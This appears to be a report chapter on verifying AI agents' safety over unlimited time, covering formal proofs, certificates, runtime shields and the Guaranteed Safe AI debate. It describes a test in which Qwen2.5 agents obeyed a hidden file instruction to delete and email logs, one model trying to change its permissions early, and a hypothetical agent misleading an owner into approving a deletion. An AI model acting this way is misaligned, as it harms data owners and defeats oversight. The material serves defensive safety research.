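Agents that share an environment for weeks also change one another's circumstances. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) ran five simulated towns for 15 days each in real time. The agents had roles such as scientist or conflict mediator and could use more than 120 tools. They kept diaries and records of their relationships, and voted on proposals, which could create or delete agents. Four towns each ran on a single model (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5-mini), and the fifth mixed them.

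All five towns started with the same roles and rules, but their outcomes ranged from stable self-government to the loss of the whole population. The differences were visible within the first week. Agents in the mixed town also behaved differently from agents running on the same model in single-model towns.

Each model had only one town, so these outcomes are not a reliable ranking of the models. The agents reacted to live news and weather as well as to each other, so small accidents could grow, and two towns with the same model might have diverged just as much as towns with different models did. A town that survived is also very weak evidence of stability, because one run without a collapse rules out only collapse probabilities above 95%.

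Emergence AI ran the experiment on a platform it built, and the experiment's incentives resemble those of a game. Agents lose abilities when they run short of resources, and their tools include punching and intimidating one another. A file agent has no comparable reason to fight over resources. The difference between the mixed town and the others is more relevant to ordinary deployments. Like Vaid's experiments, it suggests that testing an agent among copies of itself may not predict how it behaves among different agents.

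The early divergence might let operators recognise trouble after a week instead of at the end of the run. But nobody has tested this as a forecast, because Akkil and colleagues identified the pattern after the outcomes were known.

### Which of these changes could a short test reveal?

Compaction, a handover to a new model and the first misuse of a faulty tool can all change an agent's behaviour suddenly, and a clean record up to that point gives little warning. A growing context and accumulated lessons change behaviour more gradually, but in the experiments much of the change came early, within ten pages of conversation or during the first part of the agent's learning. An hour-long test could have revealed this change by giving the agent the same task at the beginning and end without restating the rules. Tests that start every task with a fresh context and full instructions would have missed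 it.

Testers do not have to wait for the sudden changes either, because most of what changes in an agent is text they can save and load. They can give a new model its predecessor's history, as Menon and colleagues did, or lower the limit at which compaction starts so that one episode contains several compactions.

However, a scaled-down test of compaction can understate or overstate the risk. In one set of conversations, the best open summariser that Wang and colleagues tried kept about 90% of the rules when the history had 10,000 tokens but only 36% when it had 100,000, so a test with short histories may understate the risk. In Chen's experiments, violations rose from 7% to 28% as the maximum length of the summary fell from 300 words to 15, so a test with very short summaries may overstate it. It is better to load a history as long as those in deployment and let the agent's usual software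 summarise it.

This approach fails when the later text does not exist yet. Nobody can load the notes that the file agent will have written after a year, the tools it will have built, or other agents' reactions to its work. The company can copy the files, notes and history of its longest-running agent into new test episodes every month, but these would only test behaviour up to about the age that agent has already reached.

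## When can a proof cover unlimited time?

A proof can cover steps that no test has reached if it starts from the rules that produce each step, because the same rules apply at step ten and at step ten billion. The usual tool is an inductive invariant, a set of states that meets three conditions:

1. The set contains every state in which the system can start.
2. From any state in the set, every possible step leads to a state in the set.
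3. The set contains no unsafe state.

A "state" here means everything that affects what the system can do next, such as the contents of its memory and files.

The first condition ensures that the system starts inside the set. If it is inside after n steps, the second condition ensures that it is still inside after n + 1. The system therefore stays inside after any number of steps, and the third condition ensures that it is never unsafe there. None of the conditions depends on how long the system runs, so whoever checks the proof only has to examine single steps. But the check must cover every step from every state in the set, including states the system would take years to reach.

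### A counter that is unsafe at a million

Suppose a counter starts at 0, rises by one at each step, and makes the system unsafe when it reaches 1,000,000. The system passes a test of 999,999 steps and fails on the next step.

If we add a rule that sends the counter from 100 back to 0, the whole numbers from 0 to 100 form an inductive invariant. The counter starts at 0, which is in the set. From any number below 100, it moves to a number no higher than 100, and from 100 it moves to 0. A million is not in the set, so the system is safe for all time.

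Without the reset rule, no such proof exists. Any set that contains 0 and meets the second condition must also contain 1, then 2, and eventually a million.

A one-step check could also have exposed the fault in the Boeing 787's generator control units, whose counter overflows after 248 days. The check covers every value the invariant allows, so unless something keeps the counter below its maximum, the check includes the maximum, where the next step causes an overflow.

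### When a true property is too weak to prove

With the reset rule, the statement "the counter is below a million" is always true, but it is not an inductive invariant. The counter never reaches 999,999, but the statement doesn't rule that number out, and the next step from there would make the statement false. The stronger statement "the counter is at most 100" is easier to prove because each step of the proof can start from a stronger assumption.

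The company has the same difficulty if a filter lets its file agent delete only files on an approved list. Suppose the agent has deleted nothing wrongly so far, but the list contains a file whose owner never approved its deletion. The next deletion may be wrongful, so "no wrongful deletion so far" does not meet the second condition. The invariant must also state that every file on the list has its owner's current approval. The proof must cover every step that changes the list or withdraws an approval. If the agent can edit the list itself, the proof fails at that step, and the developers can see what to fix.

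Another remedy is to assume that the property has held for the last K steps instead of just one. For the counter, K must be at least 999,900, because the numbers from 101 to 999,999 form a chain of 999,899 safe states that leads to the unsafe one. In other systems, using several steps can save some of the work of finding a stronger invariant. Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour (2026), in *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity*, used a K of 50,000 for a model of motorway traffic.

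Every safe system has an inductive invariant, since the set of all states it can reach meets the three conditions. The difficulty is describing that set, or a larger one that also meets them, in a form simple enough to check.

### Searching to a known depth

If a system has finitely many states, a search of limited depth can settle whether a property holds for unlimited time. In bounded model checking, a program writes a logical formula that has a solution exactly when some run of at most k steps breaks the property, and a solver searches for one. This covers every run of up to k steps, including those that never occurred in testing.

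In *Completeness and Complexity of Bounded Model Checking*, Clarke, Kroening and colleagues define a completeness threshold as a search depth such that, if no run up to that depth breaks a property, no run of any length does. For the claim that a system never enters an unsafe state, the threshold is the length of the shortest route from the start to the most distant reachable state. Any reachable unsafe state is at most that many steps from the start, so a search to that depth would find it.

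With the reset rule, every state the counter can reach is within 100 steps of its start, so a search of 100 steps is enough. Without the rule, a counter stored in 20 bits counts up to 1,048,575 before it wraps around to 0, so the threshold is 1,048,575 steps. A search to that depth finds the failure at a million.

A finite search can even settle a simple liveness property, such as "the agent eventually finishes moving the archive". An endless run through finitely many states must revisit a state. If it does so before the move is finished, the agent can repeat that loop for ever without finishing. The threshold for such a property is the length of the longest route from the start that visits no state twice.

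An agent that behaves safely in every run of T steps and then empties the archive needs a state that takes more than T steps to reach. If the developers know that the system has no such state, they can rule out this kind of agent.

But the threshold can grow exponentially with the number of variables, because each yes-or-no variable doubles the number of possible states. Twenty variables allow about a million states, and 300 allow more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Clarke and colleagues note that the threshold is often much smaller than the worst case. Even so, engineers normally use bounded model checking to find errors rather than to prove that there are none.

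### Barrier certificates

Temperatures and speeds change continuously, so a physical system may have no "next step" to check. Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues (2026), in *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems*, give three corresponding conditions. If the state x changes at the rate f(x), a barrier certificate is a smooth function B such that:

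- B(x) > 0 in every unsafe state.
- B(x) ≤ 0 in every starting state.
- Wherever B(x) = 0, the value of B falls as the system moves: ∂B/∂x₁ × f₁(x) + … + ∂B/∂xₙ × fₙ(x) < 0.

The system can only get from a starting state to an unsafe one if B rises through zero. The third condition makes this impossible, because B is always falling where it equals zero.

For example, let x be how many degrees warmer a server is than the room. Its processors heat it by at most 1 degree a minute, and it loses x/20 degrees a minute to the room, so x rises by at most 1 − x/20 degrees a minute. Suppose the server starts at most 10 degrees above room temperature and is damaged at 40 degrees above. The function B(x) = x − 30 is then a barrier certificate. B is at most −20 at the start and at least 10 where damage occurs, and when B is zero, at x = 30, x falls by at least half a degree a minute. So x never rises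 past 30, and the server never overheats, however its workload varies within the heating limit.

This proof didn't require calculating the server's temperature over time. *A Framework for Worst-Case and Stochastic Safety Verification Using Barrier Certificates*, an influential paper on the method, explains that avoiding such calculations lets the method handle nonlinear and uncertain systems directly.

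A suitable B is harder to find when a system has many variables. Kranzlmüller and colleagues train a neural network to serve as B. Their method computes bounds on the network's output over whole regions, so a training error of zero proves that the network satisfies the conditions. With ordinary training, the network would satisfy them at sample points but might violate them in between. The method succeeded in all ten attempts on each of 13 test systems with two to nine variables, with average times ranging from 0.5 to 19 seconds.

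### Random systems and Ville's inequality

A system that acts at random may have a small chance of reaching an unsafe state from anywhere, in which case it has no inductive invariant. A supermartingale certificate can still bound the probability that it ever does so. The certificate is a function V that gives every state a number, with three conditions:

- V is never negative.
- V is at least 1 in every unsafe state.
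- From any safe state, the average value of V after the next step is no higher than its present value.

Then the probability that the system ever becomes unsafe is at most V(start).

To see why, suppose we follow the system for N steps, stopping early if it becomes unsafe. V does not rise on average at any step, so its average value at the end is at most V(start). Let p be the probability that the system becomes unsafe within N steps. Runs that become unsafe end with V at least 1, and all other runs end with V at least 0, so the average is at least p. Therefore p ≤ V(start). This bound does not depend on N, so it also holds for unlimited time.

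This is a case of Ville's inequality, which *SCARCE* proves in the same way. *Time-Uniform Self-Normalized Concentration for Discounted Least Squares* (2026) contrasts it with Markov's inequality, which gives the same bound for V at one chosen time. Adding up Markov's bounds for a million times would give a bound a million times larger, while Ville's inequality covers all times with a single bound. *Comparative Analysis of Barrier-like Function Methods for Reach-Avoid Verification* (2025) uses Ville's inequality to show that a system stays safe forever with probability at least 1 minus the certificate's starting value.

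Suppose an agent has one error to repair. At each step, it removes an error with probability 2/3 and adds one with probability 1/3. It stops when no errors are left, and it becomes unsafe if it accumulates 21. Let x be the number of errors and take V = 2^(x − 21), which equals 1 when x is 21. Each step doubles V with probability 1/3 and halves it with probability 2/3, so its average after the step is

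(1/3) × 2V + (2/3) × V/2 = V.

The agent starts with x = 1, so the chance that it ever becomes unsafe is at most 2^(−20), or about one in a million.

If the agent keeps working after repairing every error, and makes a new error with probability 1/3 at each step, this certificate no longer applies. When there are no errors, V can double but cannot halve, so it rises by about 1.6 × 10^(−7) on average. From any safe state, the agent has at least a (1/3)^21 chance of making 21 errors in a row, so its hazards add up to infinity and it is certain to fail eventually.

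A certificate that rises slightly can still give a bound for a limited time. Suppose V rises by at most c per step on average, and consider the first T steps. Add c to V for every step that remains. As each step passes, the added amount falls by c, so the total does not rise on average. It starts at V(start) + cT and is still at least 1 in every unsafe state. By the argument above, the probability of becoming unsafe within T steps is at most

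V(start) + cT.

If V(start) is 0.001 and c is one in a million, the bound is 0.002 for 1,000 steps and 0.101 for 100,000 steps. For a million steps it is 1.001, which is uninformative. So a drift too small to matter in any ordinary test can make the certificate useless for an agent with no planned end date.

In *Finite-Time Regional Verification of Stochastic Nonlinear Systems*, Steinhardt and Tedrake aimed for a bound over a limited time because robots in unstructured environments face too much uncertainty for the usual guarantees.

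Any such certificate also depends on having the right probabilities for each step. If the agent above adds errors half the time instead of a third of the time, V rises on average and the bound no longer holds. *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (2026) describes a way to detect this during operation. A monitor keeps a score that starts at 1 and grows when V rises more than the certificate allows. If the certificate is valid, the score doesn't rise on average, so by Ville's inequality it has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100. Operators can therefore set an alarm at 100 and watch the score for as long as they like, with a total false-alarm risk of at most 1%. However, the system may still fail before the score reaches 100.

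### How far proofs for neural controllers have got

A neural controller is a network that reads measurements, such as a drone's position and speed, and chooses an action. Lechner, Žikelić and colleagues (2021) proved such controllers safe for unlimited time in *Infinite Time Horizon Safety of Bayesian Neural Networks*. Their networks draw their weights at random. The usual bell-shaped distributions allow extreme weights, so the controller may always have a small chance of an unsafe action. The researchers therefore rejected any weights outside a fixed interval around the average.

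They then trained a second network to mark which states belong to an inductive invariant. A solver searched for a state that broke one of the three conditions. If it found one, they trained the second network on that state and ran the search again. If the solver showed that no such state existed, the proof was complete.

The method worked on all three test systems: an unstable linear system and a pendulum held upright, each with two state variables, and a collision-avoidance task with three. With the best version of the method, each proof took between 40 seconds and 15 minutes. The systems used simplified equations made of straight-line pieces, and Lechner and colleagues warn that all methods of this kind scale poorly.

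Later work has used several kinds of proof. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) covers a controller that holds an iron ball at a set height. *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis* (Harapanahalli, Coogan and Davydov, 2026) studies a quadrotor, a four-rotor drone. *Vancomycert* (Sirman, Conway and colleagues, 2026) verifies a controller that chooses antibiotic doses. Alavi and colleagues trained controllers for large networks of oscillators, which are simple models of power grids.

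| Work | System | State variables | Does the proof cover unlimited time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lechner and colleagues | Pendulum and collision avoidance | 2 and 3 | Yes |
| *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* | Iron ball | 3 | Yes, from starting points near the target |
| Harapanahalli and colleagues | Quadrotor | 10 | Only if the drone stays in the verified region |
| Sirman and colleagues | Antibiotic doses | 1 in the proof, with 5 inputs to the network | Yes, for any number of doses |
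| Alavi and colleagues | Oscillators | 9,000 | Yes, for systems with a special structure |

The proof for the iron ball uses a Lyapunov function, which falls as the system moves towards its target. The states where the function is below a given level form an inductive invariant if the function falls at all of them except the target. Checking this can be slow even for small systems. In *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026), the check for a quadrotor moving in two dimensions took one to two hours on an ordinary processor and five to eight minutes on a graphics processor. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) includes a similar problem as a benchmark, in which a small neural network approximates the drone's physics. A proof therefore covers the real drone only if the approximation is good enough.

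Harapanahalli and colleagues trained and verified a controller for the ten-variable quadrotor in under ten minutes. They proved that the quadrotor's paths move closer together within a certain region, but they did not require the quadrotor to stay in that region, so the proof lacks the second condition of an inductive invariant.

Sirman and colleagues split their proof into a part about the network and a part about the patient. Their network has two hidden layers, with 128 and 64 units, and chooses a drug dose every 12 hours. The dose's own peak contribution to the drug concentration in the blood must be at most the safe limit minus the current concentration. A solver checks this for every permitted combination of concentration, temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight.

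Rocq, a program that checks mathematical proofs, then handles the induction over doses. Doses are far enough apart for each to peak before the next, so the drug from earlier doses is already declining when a new dose is given. If the drug level at that point is c, within the limit L, the new dose adds at most L − c. The total therefore stays within the limit after any number of doses.

This proof covers only a simplified model that treats the body as a single container. As written, its formula for the total counts only the controller's doses, not any drug already in the blood before treatment. Rocq accepts the solver's result without checking it, so a bug in the solver could invalidate the proof. A network that gave almost no medicine would also pass. Sirman and colleagues did not evaluate how well their network treats patients, because they wanted to demonstrate the proof method.

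VerSAILLE is a method by Teuber and colleagues for systems such as aircraft collision avoidance. It starts from a proof that any controller is safe for unlimited time if it stays within certain limits. A solver then checks whether a particular neural network stays within them. If developers replace the network, they must run the solver again but don't have to repeat the proof.

The 9,000 oscillators are a much larger system, and Alavi and colleagues certified another oscillator network with 13,659 state variables. Their method requires a monotone system, in which higher values now never lead to lower values later. In a traffic model, for example, more cars on the road now never means fewer cars later. The method also requires that raising any value in an unsafe state never makes that state safe.

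These conditions greatly reduce the number of states to check. The method divides the possible states into boxes and evaluates the system at the lowest and highest corners of each box. If the highest corner leads to an acceptable state, so does every other point in the box. Checking the largest network took only 13,666 simulator queries and about 13 minutes.

Two more general methods produced proofs for a model of interacting populations with two variables, but not with three or more. Alavi and colleagues' method handled 100 variables in ten seconds. The jump from three variables to thousands therefore depends on the special structure, and does not mean that every neural controller of that size can now be verified. Alavi and colleagues point out that any system fits inside a larger monotone one, but the larger system may allow unsafe behaviour that the original cannot produce.

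*A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) still describes the lack of rigorous guarantees for neural controllers as a major barrier to using them where safety is critical.

### What Rice's theorem rules out

People often cite Rice's theorem, from 1953, to argue that AI systems cannot be proved safe. The theorem is that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the program's input-output behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. A similar result holds for safety properties such as "the program never deletes the archive".

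No checker can decide, for every program, whether it ever deletes the archive. For any program P, one can write a new program that runs P with no access to the archive and then deletes the archive. The new program deletes the archive if and only if P finishes, so such a checker could also decide whether any given program finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that this is impossible.

The theorem rules out a checker that gives a correct yes or no for every program, but a checker can still prove some programs safe, find faults in others and return "unknown" for the rest. A developer who accepts only programs proven safe will reject some safe ones, but will never accept an unsafe one if the proofs are sound and the model is accurate.

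The theorem also does not prevent a developer from writing a program that is easy to prove safe. The counter with the reset rule is an example. The counter may not need the reset for its ordinary work, but the reset lets us prove in three short checks that the counter is safe for unlimited time.

Rice's theorem also assumes unlimited memory. A real computer has finitely many states, so a search to the completeness threshold could in principle settle any question about its safety. This is rarely practical, since even one kilobyte of memory has 2^8192 possible states. A single decision by a neural network of fixed size is a finite calculation too. For the networks that Lechner and colleagues studied, a solver with enough time can decide whether any permitted input leads to an unsafe output. The practical obstacles for such controllers are the size of the calculation and the need for an accurate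 model of the network's surroundings. Rice's theorem does not determine how far engineers can overcome these obstacles.

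## Can such guarantees be given for agents driven by language models?

The proofs in the previous section start from equations or a short program. A language-model agent consists of billions of learned numbers connected to live services, and nobody has a description of the whole agent that is both accurate and small enough to check. But developers can run the agent, and under some conditions finite runs can settle a question about behavior over unlimited time.

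### When a tester can stop a run

Statistical model checking estimates how often a random system has some property by running it many times and checking each run. It works most easily for bounded properties, such as "no wrongful deletion within 1,000 steps", because each run can be checked after a fixed number of steps. If the property is "no wrongful deletion ever", 1,000 clean steps don't show that a run satisfies it, because a wrongful deletion could still happen later. Legay and Delahaye (2010), in *Statistical Model Checking*, reported that no technique yet existed for checking unbounded properties of a system known only from a fixed set of recorded runs.

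A tester can cut each run off at some length. Arora and Rao explain in *The Bouquet Algorithm for Model Checking Unbounded Until* (2019) that this method counts an undecided run as one in which the event never happens, which can make the estimate inaccurate. If the event is a failure, the error makes the system look safer than it is.

*Faster Statistical Model Checking for Unbounded Temporal Properties* (Daca, Henzinger and colleagues, 2015) gives a better rule for when to stop a run of a Markov chain with finitely many states. Every run of such a chain eventually enters a set of states that it cannot leave, and then keeps visiting all of them. If none of those states is a failure, the run will never fail and the tester can stop it.

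The tester cannot see directly whether the set has an exit, but can bound the chance of having missed one. Suppose every possible move in the chain has a probability of at least p. If one of the states had an exit, the chance that the run missed it on all of k visits would be at most

(1 − p)^k.

With p = 0.01 and 500 visits to each state, this is 0.99^500, or less than 0.7%.

If the tester does not know the smallest probability, no number of visits is enough to rule out an unseen exit. If an exit has a one-in-a-million chance of being taken on each visit, a run with 500 visits will miss it 99.95% of the time, and a longer run could still miss a rarer exit. Such an exit matters however rare it is, because over unlimited time the chain is certain to take it. In an example from Daca and colleagues, adding a rare exit raises the chance of eventually reaching a particular state from 50% to 100%.

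A run can also appear to settle several times before it does. Daca and colleagues therefore require more visits for each new set, so that the permitted error halves each time and the total stays below a chosen limit. With p = 0.01 and a limit of 1%, the first set needs about 530 visits to each state, and each later set needs about 70 more than the one before. The method took 31 seconds on a model with about 1,700 trillion states, in which the smallest probability was 1/2.

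A language-model agent does not fit these conditions. Its state includes its context, which changes with every step, so the same state hardly ever recurs. Its smallest probability may also be tiny. If it were one in 10 billion, 99% confidence would take about 46 billion visits to each state. Developers can set a minimum for the model by discarding unlikely tokens, but they can't set one for the websites and people it deals with. To reason this way about an agent, someone first has to replace its context with a small number of states.

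### A shield built from ordinary logs

*Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Baheri and Wei, 2026) replaces the transcript with a few true-or-false facts about the agent's environment, such as whether the agent can write files, is in a protected directory or has already made an irreversible call. Ten such facts give at most 1,024 states, however long the transcript becomes.

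They also sort the agent's tool calls into a fixed list of types. One of these, HALT, ends the task and hands control to a person. A shield between the model and its tools lists the types of call it permits in each state. The calculation behind the shield has four steps:

1. For every combination of state and call, engineers list all the results that the call could have. They also decide in advance how many logged examples to use.
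2. The logs show how often each result occurred. A statistical inequality gives a margin around these shares, wide enough to contain the true probabilities for all combinations at once with, say, 95% confidence. If a combination has too few examples, any mixture of its listed results counts as possible.
3. A program works backwards from the end of the task. For each state s, it computes the highest possible probability V_k(s) of reaching an unsafe state within k more calls.
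4. If the result for the starting state is above the company's limit, the program forbids more calls and repeats the third step. A shield that permits only HALT always meets the limit, so the search cannot fail.

The formula for the third step is

V_k(s) = max over permitted calls, max over probabilities q within the margin, of Σ q(s′) × V_(k−1)(s′),

where the sum covers the possible next states s′. V is 1 in every unsafe state and 0 after HALT.

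This formula assumes the most harmful permitted call at every step, so the bound holds for any model behind the shield, even an adversarial one. The company can replace the model without repeating the calculation, as long as the tools, permissions, chosen facts and definition of harm stay the same.

The guarantee needs five assumptions:

- Given the facts and the call, nothing else in the history affects the next state.
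- An unsafe state is permanent.
- HALT is always available and safe.
- The environment responds to a call in the same way whichever model makes it.
- The lists of possible results are complete.

Some of these can fail in ordinary work. For example, halting halfway through moving an archive could leave it unusable.

The margins are wide when harm is rare. Suppose there are 100 combinations with two possible results each, one of them harmful, and the logs contain 4,000 examples of each combination, all harmless. At 95% confidence, the upper bound on the chance of harm is still 3.2% per call. Lowering that bound to 0.1% would take about 4.1 million examples of each combination, while a calculation designed for records without failures, like the rule of three, would need about 7,600. The method is therefore better at finding calls to forbid than at showing that a slightly risky call is safe enough.

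### Seven controllers and no unsafe outcomes

Baheri and Wei first tested the method on a small grid where they knew the true probabilities. They built shields from 100 separate sets of logs at each of two sizes, and the true worst-case risk never exceeded the certified bound. With the larger logs, the bound averaged 7.4% and the true risk 0.8%. This caution also limited what the agent could do, as one of these shields forbade about half of all combinations of state and move.

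Their second environment was a simulated file system in which the agent had to get confirmation before changing a protected file. They built the shield from 4,000 logged episodes of a scripted agent that never did anything harmful. A simpler shield treated the logged frequencies as the true probabilities, so it gave dangers absent from the logs a probability of zero. It certified a risk of zero, yet a hostile controller did harm every time. Baheri and Wei's shield treated the calls absent from the logs as uncertain and blocked those that could lead to harm. It forbade only about 4 of the 96 combinations.

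Seven controllers then ran behind this shield for 150 episodes each. One was the scripted agent, and the other six were Qwen2.5 models, which are open models from Alibaba, in three sizes and at two randomness settings. In 39 of the 150 episodes, a file contained a hidden instruction to delete the production logs and email them out. The share of unsafe episodes ranged from zero to 84.7% across controllers without the shield, and none of the 1,050 episodes with the shield was unsafe.

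Without the shield, the largest model followed the hidden instruction to an unsafe outcome in 31 of the 39 attacked episodes. The shield prevented all 31, and the model still completed 55.3% of its tasks, the same share as without it. The shield also raised the middle-sized model's success rate from 3.3% to 38.7%. This model kept trying to change its permissions before getting confirmation, and when the shield blocked the call, it went back and got the confirmation.

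By the rule of three, 150 episodes without an unsafe outcome put each controller's rate of such outcomes below 2%, with 95% confidence. Three of the models ran without randomness, so their episodes may have been very similar, which would make this evidence weaker. The theorem gives a stronger reason to trust the shield, but only if its assumptions hold. Those assumptions are easy to satisfy in a sandbox with six tools, where the model can reply only with a tool's name. Real agents also choose file paths, write messages and run code, and a model much more capable than Qwen2.5 has more chances to find an effect that the engineers left off their lists.

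### Why the guarantee covers a bounded task

The chosen facts will rarely capture everything that matters. A deletion might work differently when the disk is nearly full, for example, although no fact records how full it is. Let η be the largest difference that such hidden history can make to the probabilities of the next state, added up over all possible next states. At each step, it can move at most η/2 of probability from harmless results to harmful ones. Baheri and Wei prove that over T steps this adds at most

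T × η/2

to the certified risk. If η is 0.0001, the addition is 0.5% for a task of 100 steps and 5% for 1,000 steps. At 20,000 steps it reaches 100%, and the bound is useless. A file agent that makes one call a minute gets there in two weeks.

Logs can show that η is large, but not that it is as small as 0.0001. Baheri and Wei tested whether the next state depended on the previous one, given the current state and the call. They found no such dependence in the full file system. When they removed the fact used to record confirmation, the test detected a problem in 4 of the 7 combinations with enough data.

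However, the largest difference measured in the full file system was 0.08, and chance alone could have produced one of 0.20. Detecting a difference of 0.0001 would require on the order of 100 million examples of each combination. A test that looks back only one state can also miss slow changes, such as a disk that fills over weeks. Baheri and Wei conclude that the test can show that a set of facts is inadequate, but never that it is adequate.

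The risk does not grow with time if the shield forbids every call that could lead to harm through any listed result. V is then zero for every k. Hidden history can change the probabilities of the listed results, but none of them leads to harm, so the Tη/2 term disappears too. The states that the agent can still reach form an inductive invariant, so the guarantee has no time limit. The file-system shield appears to be of this kind, since its certified risk was 0.00.

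Such a guarantee depends entirely on whether the engineers have listed every possible result of each action. Suppose an owner approves deleting a folder, and the engineers have listed two results, "folder deleted" and "error". If the folder contains a link to somebody else's archive and the tool follows links, it will delete the archive too, which is a third result that nobody listed. More logs would help only if they happened to include such a folder.

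### Reliability models fitted to agents' records

The states of a Markov chain can also come from the data. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) describes a program that groups the steps in an agent's logs by their features, such as planning, calling a tool or retrying, and then fits a chain in which every run ends in success or failure. The chain can estimate how often the agent would finish within a larger number of steps, or how much a backup tool might help, without new tests.

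The program accepts a chain only if it passes two checks. One compares the predicted and actual numbers of steps that successful runs take. The other tests whether also using the previous state improves the fit to the logs enough to justify the extra complexity. The second check is essential because the first can miss this dependence on earlier states. In 15 artificial data sets where the next state depended on the last two, the first check passed all 15 and the second rejected them all. The chain in *SafetyDrift* failed a similar test for dependence on earlier states.

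For each of seven types of agent, the researchers fitted a Markov chain to 200 runs and compared its predictions with 200 other runs. The predicted chance of success within a given number of steps was never more than 5.3 percentage points off. But all the runs were computer simulations of Markov chains, so the result shows only that the program can recover such a chain where one exists. Whether real agents behave like Markov chains remains untested, because the public logs lack the necessary detail.

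Even a chain that passes both checks provides little information about rare failures. To avoid probabilities of zero, the program adds one imaginary example of every possible move. In a chain with five intermediate states, a state that the agent has visited 1,000 times without a failure gets a failure probability of 1/1,007 per visit. The agent's true rate could be a thousand times lower. The model also assumes that every run ends, so it does not describe an agent that works indefinitely.

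### The dispute over "Guaranteed Safe AI"

A more ambitious proposal is to seek guarantees about the consequences of an AI system's actions in the world. The position paper *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings, and a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then provides a proof that the system meets the specification, or a bound on the probability of harm. This guarantee holds if the world model is right.

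They argue that tests alone cannot support guarantees over long periods, because the situations an AI system faces will change, partly through the use of AI. Their proposal allows a failure rate above zero. When a critic thought otherwise, Agustín Martínez Suñe replied online that the specification can itself be a limit on the probability of harm.

The main objection is that nobody can build a world model good enough to prove anything useful about. Nora Ammann, who co-wrote the paper, replied to this and other criticisms in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). In the comments, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who had attended the workshop behind the original paper, called the programme "vaporware" and asked for a demonstration. He complained that advocates talk about closed, well-understood domains when they defend its feasibility, but about current and near-future AI in general when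 they argue that it is needed. Another commenter asked how anyone would model human psychology well enough to prove that an AI system won't exploit it.

Ammann replies that a model can be correct without being precise. A model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees is correct whether the temperature is 20 degrees or 49. To cover human behaviour, a model can allow a range of actions, and the proof must then hold for all of them. But a range wide enough to include everything people might do often includes something harmful. For example, if the model allows the file's owner to approve any deletion after reading any message, no proof can show that the agent never obtains a mistaken approval.

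Dalrymple and colleagues give three further replies. The first is that a proof can allow for errors in the model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy that is safe according to the model is safe in reality for n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. With ε at 1 in 10,000, this lower bound is 99% for 100 steps but 37% for 10,000. Errors in the model accumulate like a constant hazard, so the proof supports no claim about unlimited time unless ε falls toward zero fast enough.

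Their second reply is that an AI system able to carry out complicated, dangerous plans would show that accurate world models are possible. This is less convincing, because the system needs to find only one plan that works, while a proof has to cover everything the system might do. The system's knowledge may also be in a form that no person or verifier can read.

The third reply is that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and this one at least makes them explicit. That is an advantage because engineers can check and monitor explicit assumptions, but the assumptions may still be false.

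The two sides disagree less about narrower uses. Ammann considers the approach promising for electricity grids and supply chains, but not for chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended for safety to be specified formally. Ammann therefore concedes much of the critics' case about general-purpose agents. Steve Omohundro, another author of the paper, defends "gatekeepers" that check an AI system's outputs before they take effect. His example is a DNA synthesis machine that makes only sequences on a list approved by a biosafety board. The gatekeeper only has to check whether a sequence is on the list, not predict what it would do in a human body.

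The largest test of these ideas, the Safeguarded AI programme, has also narrowed its aims. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funding body, started the programme in 2024 under Dalrymple. He explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that the programme dropped its plan to fund specialised AI systems because he expected general models to gain most of the necessary abilities anyway. His leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall for critical infrastructure.

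Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised plan of May 2026, moves £18 million from machine learning to tools for modelling and proof. It also describes timely international agreement on gatekeepers as less likely than before. The programme runs until the end of 2027, and its first applications are in cybersecurity, where engineers have already verified substantial software. For example, seL4, the verified core of an operating system, withstood sustained attacks by testers in a project that included a helicopter. A verified firewall could limit the damage an agent can do to a power grid, but verifying it would not prove that the agent behaves well.

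Ammann expects that as AI takes over the search for proofs, trust will depend mainly on the specifications and assumptions, which people will still have to examine. That leaves the question of which harms people can specify.

### Harms that a rule on tool calls can express

A shield can enforce a rule if a program can tell from the proposed call and a reliable record of the situation whether the call breaks the rule. Such rules cover many of the harms that worry a company, but not some of the most serious ones.

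| Harm | Can a rule on tool calls prevent it? |
|---|---|
| Deleting a file without its owner's approval | Yes, if the agent cannot alter the record of approvals |
| Spending more than £1,000 a month | Yes, if the shield keeps the running total and the agent has no other way to pay |
| Emailing confidential data outside the company | Yes, but only by blocking harmless messages too, such as all outside email once the agent has read a confidential file |
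| Writing code with a hidden flaw | Only for flaws that someone can define and a program can check |
| Misleading a user in a report | No, because honest and dishonest reports use the same call |
| Giving bad advice | No, because the harm depends on the person and on what happens next |

Dalrymple and colleagues use harmful advice to show why some specifications are hard to write. Whether advice does harm can depend on many facts about the world, so a rule against harmful advice would need a very detailed world model. They consider forbidding only advice that the AI system believes is harmful, but a verifier would then need to determine reliably what the system believes. Deception raises the same problem, since it depends on what the system believes as well as on what it writes.

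Harms that a rule cannot express can also undermine the rules a shield enforces. The file agent could tell an owner that a folder contains only old copies when the folder actually holds the originals. If the owner then approves the deletion, the shield will permit it, and it will count as safe under the certificate.

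## How can a deployment be arranged so that finite evidence is enough?

A company that cannot prove its agent safe for unlimited time can still deploy it in a way that bases each decision only on what the evidence supports. The company can restart the agent regularly, approve it for short periods, expand its use in steps and watch for signs that it has got worse.

### Restarting from a tested state

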